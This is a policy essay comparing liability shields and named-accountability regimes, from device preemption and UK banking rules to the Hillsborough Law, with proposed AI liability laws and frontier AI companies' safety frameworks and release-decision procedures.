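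The best argument for preemption, which Justice Antonin Scalia made in *Riegel*, is that juries see only the people a product has hurt, because the patients who benefit are not in court. Suppose an approved heart device saves 500 patients a year and kills 5, while a redesign would kill nobody but save only 450. The FDA would prefer the approved device, which leaves 45 more people alive each year. A jury would see the family of one of the five who died and hear an expert explain how the redesign would have saved him.

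Uniform rules also have value. Different labels for each of the fifty states would raise costs, and companies that fear lawsuits might list so many remote dangers that users overlook the serious ones. In *Durnell*, Kavanaugh added that it is unfair to punish a company for using a label the government required.

These arguments assume that the regulator made the comparison and has kept it up to date. For many devices it made the comparison only once, for an earlier model. Benjamin Rome, Daniel Kramer and Aaron Kesselheim reported in 2014 that the FDA had approved 77 original applications for pacemakers and similar heart implants since 1979, and 5,829 supplements that changed them. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, through one such supplement. The wires could fracture, causing needless shocks or preventing necessary ones, and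 Medtronic withdrew them in 2007 after doctors had implanted about 268,000. Courts then cited *Riegel* in dismissing the patients' claims. This greatly reduced Medtronic's exposure, but the company still paid $268 million in 2010 to settle the litigation.

Pesticide approvals can also become outdated, because the EPA must review each registration only once every 15 years. It reaffirmed its view of glyphosate in an interim decision in 2020, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in 2022. The majority in *Durnell* responded to the concern about outdated approvals by listing the EPA's powers to demand new data, order new warnings and cancel registrations, and the companies' duty to report harmful effects. But the agency may not use its powers, particularly if doing so means admitting that it approved a dangerous product.

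The duty to report works only if companies obey it. Guidant, a maker of heart defibrillators, discovered in 2002 that one model could short-circuit. It corrected the fault in new units but kept selling old ones, and told doctors only in 2005, after a 21-year-old student had died. The company later pleaded guilty to withholding information from the FDA and paid more than $296 million. Prosecutors can punish such concealment only if somebody discovers it. Lawsuits can expose it because patients' lawyers can demand internal documents, but the Supreme Court limited these lawsuits in 2001, when it ruled that patients cannot sue a device company for deceiving the FDA.

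It is harder to tell whether *Riegel* made devices less safe. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA considered likely to cause serious harm or death. Of these, 21 involved devices with full premarket approval and 80 involved devices that had come through the quicker route in *Lohr*. Full approval may catch more faults, but the difference could also arise because far more devices use the quicker route. The counts are also a poor measure of *Riegel*'s effect, because most of the period came before companies could have changed their designs in response to the ruling. A better test would compare injuries per patient from shielded and unshielded devices over several years before and after 2008.

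### Illinois and the published safety plan

Some AI bills would also shield developers from liability, but without requiring a regulator's approval. Under Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and backed by OpenAI, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an injured person could not win by proving ordinary carelessness.

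According to PPC Land (2026), the bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them, but the developer may black out trade secrets. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for such models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency study its models.

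No official would have to conclude that the model was safe or the protocol adequate. Monsanto could at least point to decades of EPA reviews, whereas a developer could qualify for this shield with a document it wrote itself. Even the agreement with a federal agency would give the agency access for research and evaluation, but the shield would not depend on what the agency found. The case for trusting an expert regulator over a jury does not apply, because no regulator would have to judge whether the model was safe.

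The threshold would also produce odd results. If a developer's carelessness let a model help someone kill 99 people, and property damage stayed below $1 billion, the families could sue under ordinary law, but if 100 people died, the shield would bar their claims. Most liability rules instead expect more care where the possible harm is greater. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

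Developers may also benefit from ignorance under a recklessness standard. A developer that released a model despite an alarming test result might be reckless, while one that never ran the test might only be negligent, and so escape liability if its published protocol met the bill's terms. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment judged these two developers about equally harshly.

OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Kavanaugh made the same argument for uniformity about labels, and it has some force for a product that a company releases everywhere at once. But lawmakers can set uniform safety standards without giving careless developers immunity. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against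 all liability".

Anthropic instead backed Senate Bill 3261. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would require developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. The duty to follow the plan is an important difference, since a company that ignored its own plan would be breaking the law. The attorney general would set up a system for companies and the public to report safety incidents. Cutinello gives the thresholds as $500 million in yearly revenue for frontier developers and $25 million for chatbot providers. Munis reports that developers would also be liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

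Bill Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 went to a committee in February. In July, Illinois instead enacted a third bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety information and, from 2028, undergo outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

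Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, as with similar laws in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An injured person therefore cannot sue a developer for violating the act. This restriction protects developers much less than SB 3444 would have, because it does not by itself rule out an ordinary negligence claim. A published plan that the company ignored might be good evidence for such a claim.

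Other state bills would make lawsuits easier. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026) would create product liability claims against AI developers for defective design and inadequate warnings, much like those patients bring against drug companies. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would put more liability on developers.

### Federal proposals

In a nonbinding legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, developers would no longer face different AI rules in different states, even though the federal government had not judged whether their models were safe.

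The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offers more in exchange. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal centre with a budget of $100 million a year would license independent auditors to judge whether each company's precautions were adequate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, but points out that the draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds the precautions inadequate. The centre could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but might not be able to penalise it for ignoring the auditor's findings.

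For three years, the draft would also override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws that apply generally. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, but a statute written for AI developers, such as the product liability bill in Illinois, would be more likely to be overridden. No existing preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its wording. After *Durnell*, Congress would be wise to state explicitly whether a jury's verdict counts as regulation.

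In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill closer to a system of approval. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks but had published no text by mid-month.

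A power to block a model differs from a duty to approve it, because officials who only have the power to block may never examine the model. If they do examine it and let it go ahead, the developer can argue that they accepted its safeguards. Their failure to block a model they never examined is no evidence of that, just as in *Lohr* the FDA had not judged the pacemaker's design. A bill that treated both cases as clearance would protect developers whose models nobody had checked. The duty of care could protect the public better than either a power to block or a duty to approve, but only if injured people, and not just the government, can enforce it.

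The Democratic proposals in October relied more on lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

| Proposal | What it rests on | Effect on lawsuits or state law | Latest known stage |
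|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Disclosure, or an EU or federal commitment | Bars claims for critical harms without intent or recklessness | Back in the Assignments committee, May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Disclosure, with a duty to follow the plan | Adds liability for harm to children | Sent to committee, February 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and outside audits | Only the attorney general can enforce it | Law; mostly in force from January 2027 |
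| White House framework | Neither disclosure nor approval | Asks Congress to override state AI laws | Recommendations only, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure and licensed auditors | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
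| House Democratic draft | Claims for damages | Makes it easier to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

American nuclear operators pay into shared insurance pools, which paid out about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, has suggested that compulsory insurance would be a decent step for AI because insurers would have to estimate the risks realistically. Weil warns against copying the nuclear system without its safety regulation, since preventing a meltdown is much better understood than preventing an AI catastrophe. If the government covered the largest losses without regulating the developers, taxpayers would bear the risk and the companies would have less reason to reduce it.

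## Rules that name a responsible person in advance, and their record

Some laws establish in advance who must answer if something goes wrong. Britain does this for bank executives and for ministers who overrule their officials on spending, and the United States does it for company accounts. A British bill would also require officials to tell inquiries what they know. Insurance and liability rules, by contrast, determine who pays after a disaster, when the people involved may already have spent years preparing their excuses.

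### Bank executives with written duties

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on the banking crisis complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament designed the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, to prevent both excuses. A bank must make a named executive responsible for each major function, such as its computer systems or its control of lending risks. A regulator vets the executive, and a Statement of Responsibilities lists what the executive is accountable for.

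If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the executive, but it must prove he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An earlier version would have made executives prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped it before it took effect.

Two regulators run the regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The FCA opened 34 investigations in the first four and a half years, and they led to one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The law firms HSF Kramer and Ashurst later obtained the FCA's figures for senior managers.

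| Period | Cases opened | Cases closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 | HSF Kramer |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 | HSF Kramer |
| January to October 2024 | 1 | 16 | HSF Kramer |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | – | Ashurst |

Three of the seven most recent cases concerned chief executives. The drop in 2024 came during a general move away from long investigations. By Ashurst's count, the FCA had 591 open cases of all kinds in 2023 and 376 in July 2025.

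A low number of penalties doesn't by itself show whether the regime works. It could mean that executives take more care because they know they will have to answer for their decisions, or that the regulator is timid. A critic quoted by MoneyAge doubted the first explanation because the FCA had closed so many of its cases without action. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but those firms were answering their regulator, and the survey had no comparison group.

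### Does the named person become a scapegoat?

The main objection to naming people in advance is that it supplies a scapegoat. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Sabis, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built and run the system. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure Sabis was ready. He had accepted its assurances without enough checking.

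Under the regime, Abarca had to answer for the supplier's work even though TSB had contracted it out, so the use of the market, one of Hood's agency strategies, did not protect him. The case also gives some support to the objection. Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined, although the whole board had approved the move and a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May criticised the directors for not asking harder questions.

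Whether a named person is a scapegoat depends on what they could have done. Abarca could have refused to vouch for Sabis, so he was held responsible for his own choice, even if others also deserved blame. Derek Lewis was in a worse position at the Prison Service, where a document made him responsible for operations while the home secretary kept pressing him about them. A statement of duties is fair to the person who signs it only if it also gives them the authority to stop the project.

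The "reasonable steps" test also has the side effect of encouraging executives who expect to need this defence to keep minutes, commission reviews and collect signed assurances from subordinates. Some of that work prevents failures, but some only creates a record, like the police forms that Farrow describes. The regime therefore makes delegation and herding less useful as protection but rewards fixed protocols.

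### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government consulted on loosening the regime in July 2025 and announced its decisions in April 2026. It and the regulators want to halve the burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the changes to the law:

- The Certification Regime, under which firms must check every year that certain staff below the top level are fit for their jobs, would leave the statute book.
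- Firms could appoint some senior managers after their own checks and simply notify the regulator.
- Parliament would repeal the detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities and let the regulators write their own.

On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The FCA thinks this could help save firms £229.9 million a year. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could be appointed if companies vet their own candidates.

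Much of the case for cutting certification is convincing. Large firms told the Treasury that they carried out thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate had become a formality. Senior managers whom the regulator no longer vets would still have the same duties and face the same penalties. But most of the evidence came from the firms that pay for certification. Of the 54 organisations that HM Treasury lists as respondents, only the Financial Services Consumer Panel represents customers.

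The change to the statements carries more risk. Firms complained about having to update them for temporary delegations and interim cover, and recommended keeping internal records instead. Such records might be enough, but a failure can easily happen while someone is standing in for the named executive. The regulator would then depend on the firm's own account of who was in charge. A few respondents feared that cutting too many senior roles would leave gaps in accountability or put too much on the people who remain.

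The consultation offers some support for the worry that good candidates stay away. Several firms said the British rules on individual accountability deterred candidates, particularly Americans. But they gave no figures, and they also complained about slow approvals and rules that delay part of an executive's pay. Some deterrence may be useful if it discourages people who want the post but don't want to answer for it.

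### Signing the company's accounts

Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, told Congress in February 2002 that he had not known its accounts were false and was not an accountant. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no important false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for doing so wilfully.

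Because executives certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only "as far as they know", they can still claim that they didn't know about a fraud. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs testified against him. He said that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. One of those finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and received 27 months in prison. Many companies now also have lower managers sign certificates for their own units, which can reveal errors but also gives the chief executive somebody to blame.

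Studies disagree about whether investors value the signatures. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no detectable effect on share prices. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust. But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found that the shares of companies that certified rose.

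Behaviour seems to have changed more clearly than prices. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act. But they did more to improve their results by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. A chief executive who postpones research to meet a profit target can honestly certify the accounts, because the profit is real even if the decision harms the company.

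Executives also appear to have become more defensive. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that American companies cut investment and research and held more cash after the act, compared with British and Canadian companies. The act also tightened auditing and board rules, so neither study can isolate the effect of the signature.

### Ministers who overrule their officials

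Unlike most delegation, the British rule on spending moves responsibility up to the minister. The senior civil servant in each department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its money. Spending must be within the department's legal powers, proper, good value and feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction. The Institute for Government explains that the official then carries out the plan, but the minister bears responsibility for it.

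Since 2011 the government has been expected to publish ministerial directions. If one must stay secret for a time, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction protects the official before a select committee. A direction therefore shifts blame, but it helps accountability because the blame moves to the person who made the decision.

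Directions were rare until the pandemic. Hansard (2000) records 26 between 1990 and July 2000, with no more than five in any year. The early figures are too low, because until December 1994 departments did not have to tell the Treasury about directions on value for money, according to Hansard (1999). Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2015) gives the Treasury's count of 27 between 2005 and 2015. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020.

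Most of the directions in 2020 concerned support for businesses during Covid. Officials could not show in a few days that such schemes would be good value, and ministers had sound reasons not to wait. Ministers may thus issue a direction when they and their officials agree to take a risk, as well as when they disagree, so a high number of directions isn't a sign of bad government.

A low number of directions may be more worrying than a high one. In 2013 the Institute for Government pointed out that no accounting officer had sought a direction since 2010, although the government's own reviewers had rated 31 of 191 major projects as in serious difficulty or close to it. Perhaps officials had talked ministers out of worse plans. But Prospect suggests that asking for a direction may limit an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer even when the direction proves to be a mistake.

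The plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda illustrates the second half of that judgement. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's most senior civil servant, wrote that he lacked evidence that the plan would deter enough people to be worth its cost. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him to proceed. By the time a new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024, it had cost about £700 million, and four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily. Anyone can read who decided and what she had been told, but Patel left the post in September 2022, when the prime minister changed, and never had to answer for the result as home secretary.

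The rule makes it hard for a minister to overrule an official on spending and later claim to have followed advice. It doesn't cover pressure on matters other than money, and it works only if the official is willing to object. In Robodebt, officials removed the legal warning from the papers. A similar rule would have required them to raise the warning, but they might have broken that rule too.

### A duty to tell inquiries the truth

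In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would create a duty of candour for public bodies and officials who deal with inquiries and inquests. It would require whoever runs a public body to take all reasonable steps to ensure that it complies, though it doesn't name a person for each task.

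The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a two-stage duty to help inquiries. Officials would first have to tell an inquiry if they have relevant information, without waiting to be asked. Once the inquiry directs them to help, they would have to hand over what they have, point out what matters most and correct any errors, "without favour to their own" position. Breaking the duty would carry up to two years in prison if the person meant to obstruct the inquiry or, at the second stage, was reckless about obstructing it. A separate offence would cover officials who seriously and improperly mislead the public.

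Public bodies must normally also give the inquiry a statement of their position. This could make it harder for them to move in stages from denial to excuse to confession, because they would have to commit to a position before they knew what others would reveal. Somers-Joce (2025), in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?*, notes that the duty generally applies earlier than existing disclosure duties.

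The bill would also cover some contractors. A company that supplied software to a public body could be subject to the duty if defects in the software seriously affected the public, and the same would presumably apply to a supplier of AI. But a company counts as a service provider only if it has a direct contract with the public body, so a subcontractor might not be covered unless it had health and safety responsibilities.

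The duty mainly weakens presentational strategies, above all silence and false excuses. An official could still publish true but unwelcome news on a busy day, and ministers could still delegate risky decisions. The duty also can't recover unrecorded conversations. Officials who fear prosecution may write less down, or let lawyers draft everything they say. *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament*, a briefing by the law firm Keoghs, predicts higher litigation costs and a change in defence strategies.

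Enforcement may be light, judging by the closest precedent. Since November 2014, NHS trusts in England have had a duty to tell patients about serious errors in their care. The first prosecution for breaching it came in 2020, when a Plymouth hospital trust admitted that it had not been open with a bereaved family in time. A court ordered the trust to pay £12,565, most of it legal costs.

The duty initially would not have covered ombudsmen, although Robodebt showed how badly officials can mislead one. In January 2026 the Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) asked the government to include them. The government now plans to extend the duty to key ombudsman investigations and to inquiries into police misconduct and serious healthcare incidents, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*.

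The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would exempt MPs and peers from the offence of misleading the public, except when they act as ministers. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), one peer argued that the threat of prosecution would chill parliamentary debate. ExecProsec's campaign piece *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law* replies that the law already protects whatever members say in Parliament, and that the offence should cover only what they say elsewhere. This answers the point about debate, but it is less persuasive on the government's other reason for the exemption, that ordinary members don't take decisions for the state.

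The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after the government agreed that it would cover the intelligence services through a secure process (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It was expected to become law within weeks, but on 26 November UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* still listed it as before the House of Lords. ExecProsec expects a vote on the exemption for MPs and peers on 7 December.

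## Company and government documents: who would answer for an AI decision

A British bank must name the executive who answers for each of its major functions. AI developers face no equally strict rule, so anyone asking who would answer for a harmful model starts with the developers' own documents. The most important are their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for, the safeguards those abilities require and who decides whether to release a model.

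A hypothetical case shows how the procedures would work. A company has finished a powerful model, and its testers want three more weeks to find out whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A rival released a similar model last week, and the sales department wants to launch on Monday.

### Who would decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, together make the "ultimate determination" about release. The procedure includes no tie-break if the two disagree. Before they decide, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board of directors normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some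 of its directors.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee alone makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. The person who makes the final decisions also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision.

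A "Launch Review forum" at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approves model releases (Google, 2026). According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google can release a model widely. Google added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls that section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement. If a Google release went wrong, a parliamentary committee would first have to find out who sat on the forum and what each member had argued for.

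Anthropic and OpenAI are clearer about who answers for a decision than most of the public bodies in earlier sections. Neither chief executive could claim, as Michael Howard did about the prisons, that the decision was somebody else's. OpenAI also promises to document the advisory group's reasoning and to let employees request a summary, so the company would have an internal record if its chief executive overruled the group.

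It is less clear to whom the chief executive would have to explain the decision. OpenAI's duties under California and European law fall on companies, not people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks there, which gives European regulators a company in their jurisdiction. But unless those directors can stop a release, they might end up like TSB's chief information officer, who answered for a computer system that another company had built.

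The testers who want three more weeks could object at either company. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. All staff with regular clearance could see it until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some details had become too sensitive to share so widely. Their objections can make a careless release harder to hide, but the testers can't stop it.

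### When a rival has already released

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It said that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

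Anthropic can now justify releasing a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by other companies' models. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 3 per cent with existing models and would be 3.2 per cent with one more. The company can truthfully say that it has added only 0.2 percentage points. Five companies could each say the same while together adding a full percentage point.

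This comes close to the excuse that Dennis Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done it anyway. But Anthropic is also making a claim about consequences. If a pause would leave the world less safe, releasing the model may be the right choice, and the company can justify the release without denying its part in the danger. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that the company can therefore signal that it finds the industry's risks unacceptably high and still go ahead.

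If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a real check where the temptation is greatest. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of everyone or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards. In the invented case, a rival with weak safeguards has just released a model, so neither promise would apply. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

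OpenAI's equivalent clause lets it lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework had singled out this clause. The duty to announce is the clause's best feature, because outsiders would at least know when to ask questions. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions hold, and staying more protective than the least careful developer may not require much.

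Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to ConductAtlas, the current version acknowledges that Google's security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. That is true of model theft, since thieves will go to the least protected company, but the acknowledgement doesn't by itself permit Google to relax its own measures.

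### A framework under pressure: Astra

OpenAI's framework slowed a release in 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unfinished model, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and "great cost and delays". OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

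An organisation that used its framework only to deflect blame would not have made this sacrifice. But embarrassment may also have contributed, because OpenAI's models had just been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, yet on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it still described the update as something it would do. A company can give up a lot to follow a protocol that doesn't cover the situation it faces.

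### Testers who do not certify

Developers test their own models, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now also test some of them before release by agreement with the companies. Neither body has the legal power to approve or forbid a release. In 2024 the British institute wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". That November, the two countries' institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

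A company that says "the British government tested our model" may be telling the truth, but listeners can easily assume that the government also approved it, when it did not. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction about a pacemaker in *Medtronic v. Lohr*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire a private external auditor by 31 December 2026, under deadlines that the White House published on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The deadlines carry out the voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments: an internal safety team and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent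 board committee review compliance by that date.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. None of the published deadlines gives an auditor the power to stop a release. Enforcement may come indirectly through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. Its chairman helps lead the task force behind the accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is unclear whether the commission would treat a broken pledge on AI safety as deception.

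Some companies have gone further voluntarily. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and the assessors can talk to employees, who may know what the official reports leave out. But OpenAI's legal framework still says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

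Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, and they can publish their criticisms. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their verdict may therefore arrive after the release, which makes the review more useful for judging a decision than for delaying or stopping it.

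### Practices that could serve as excuses

The practices in the table are documented, and each has a plausible safety reason. The last column is a projection of what a company might say after a disaster. No company has said these things, and none of the practices shows an intention to avoid blame.

| Strategy | Documented practice | Safety reason | Possible excuse (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
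| Fixed protocol | Companies publish frameworks, and an outsider checks each year that Anthropic followed its procedures | Staff set the rules before commercial pressure peaks | "We followed our framework" |
| Delegation | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors | Outsiders may find faults that staff miss | "The auditors raised no objection" |
| Herding | Companies take account of rivals' safeguards, and OpenAI proposes common limits | One careful company can't make the industry safe | "Nobody did more than we did" |
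| Vague standards | Anthropic requires a "strong argument" for safety instead of fixed tests | Tests go out of date as models change | "The argument looked strong at the time" |
| Keeping a low profile | Companies redact reports or publish them late | Some details could help attackers | "We could not disclose that" |
| Making individuals bear the risk | OpenAI limits Astra's strongest hacking tools to selected testers | Defenders can use the tools before attackers get them | "The user broke our conditions" |

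Anthropic says its yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass such a review every year and still release a dangerous model. A protocol like this could protect a company without protecting the public. Checking only whether people followed the rules is still better than no review, since skipped steps are a common reason rushed releases go wrong.

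Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear example of late reporting. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a short model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Google said it regarded the first release as experimental, although the public could already use it. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking a promise of openness. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. That reply answers the suspicion that nobody had tested the model, but doesn't explain why the public had to wait for the model card.

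Some delay in publishing risk reports may be worthwhile. Anthropic publishes its full reports every three to six months instead of with each model, and argues that the slower schedule allows more thorough work. It must still publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a risky model that it uses only internally, it allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis.

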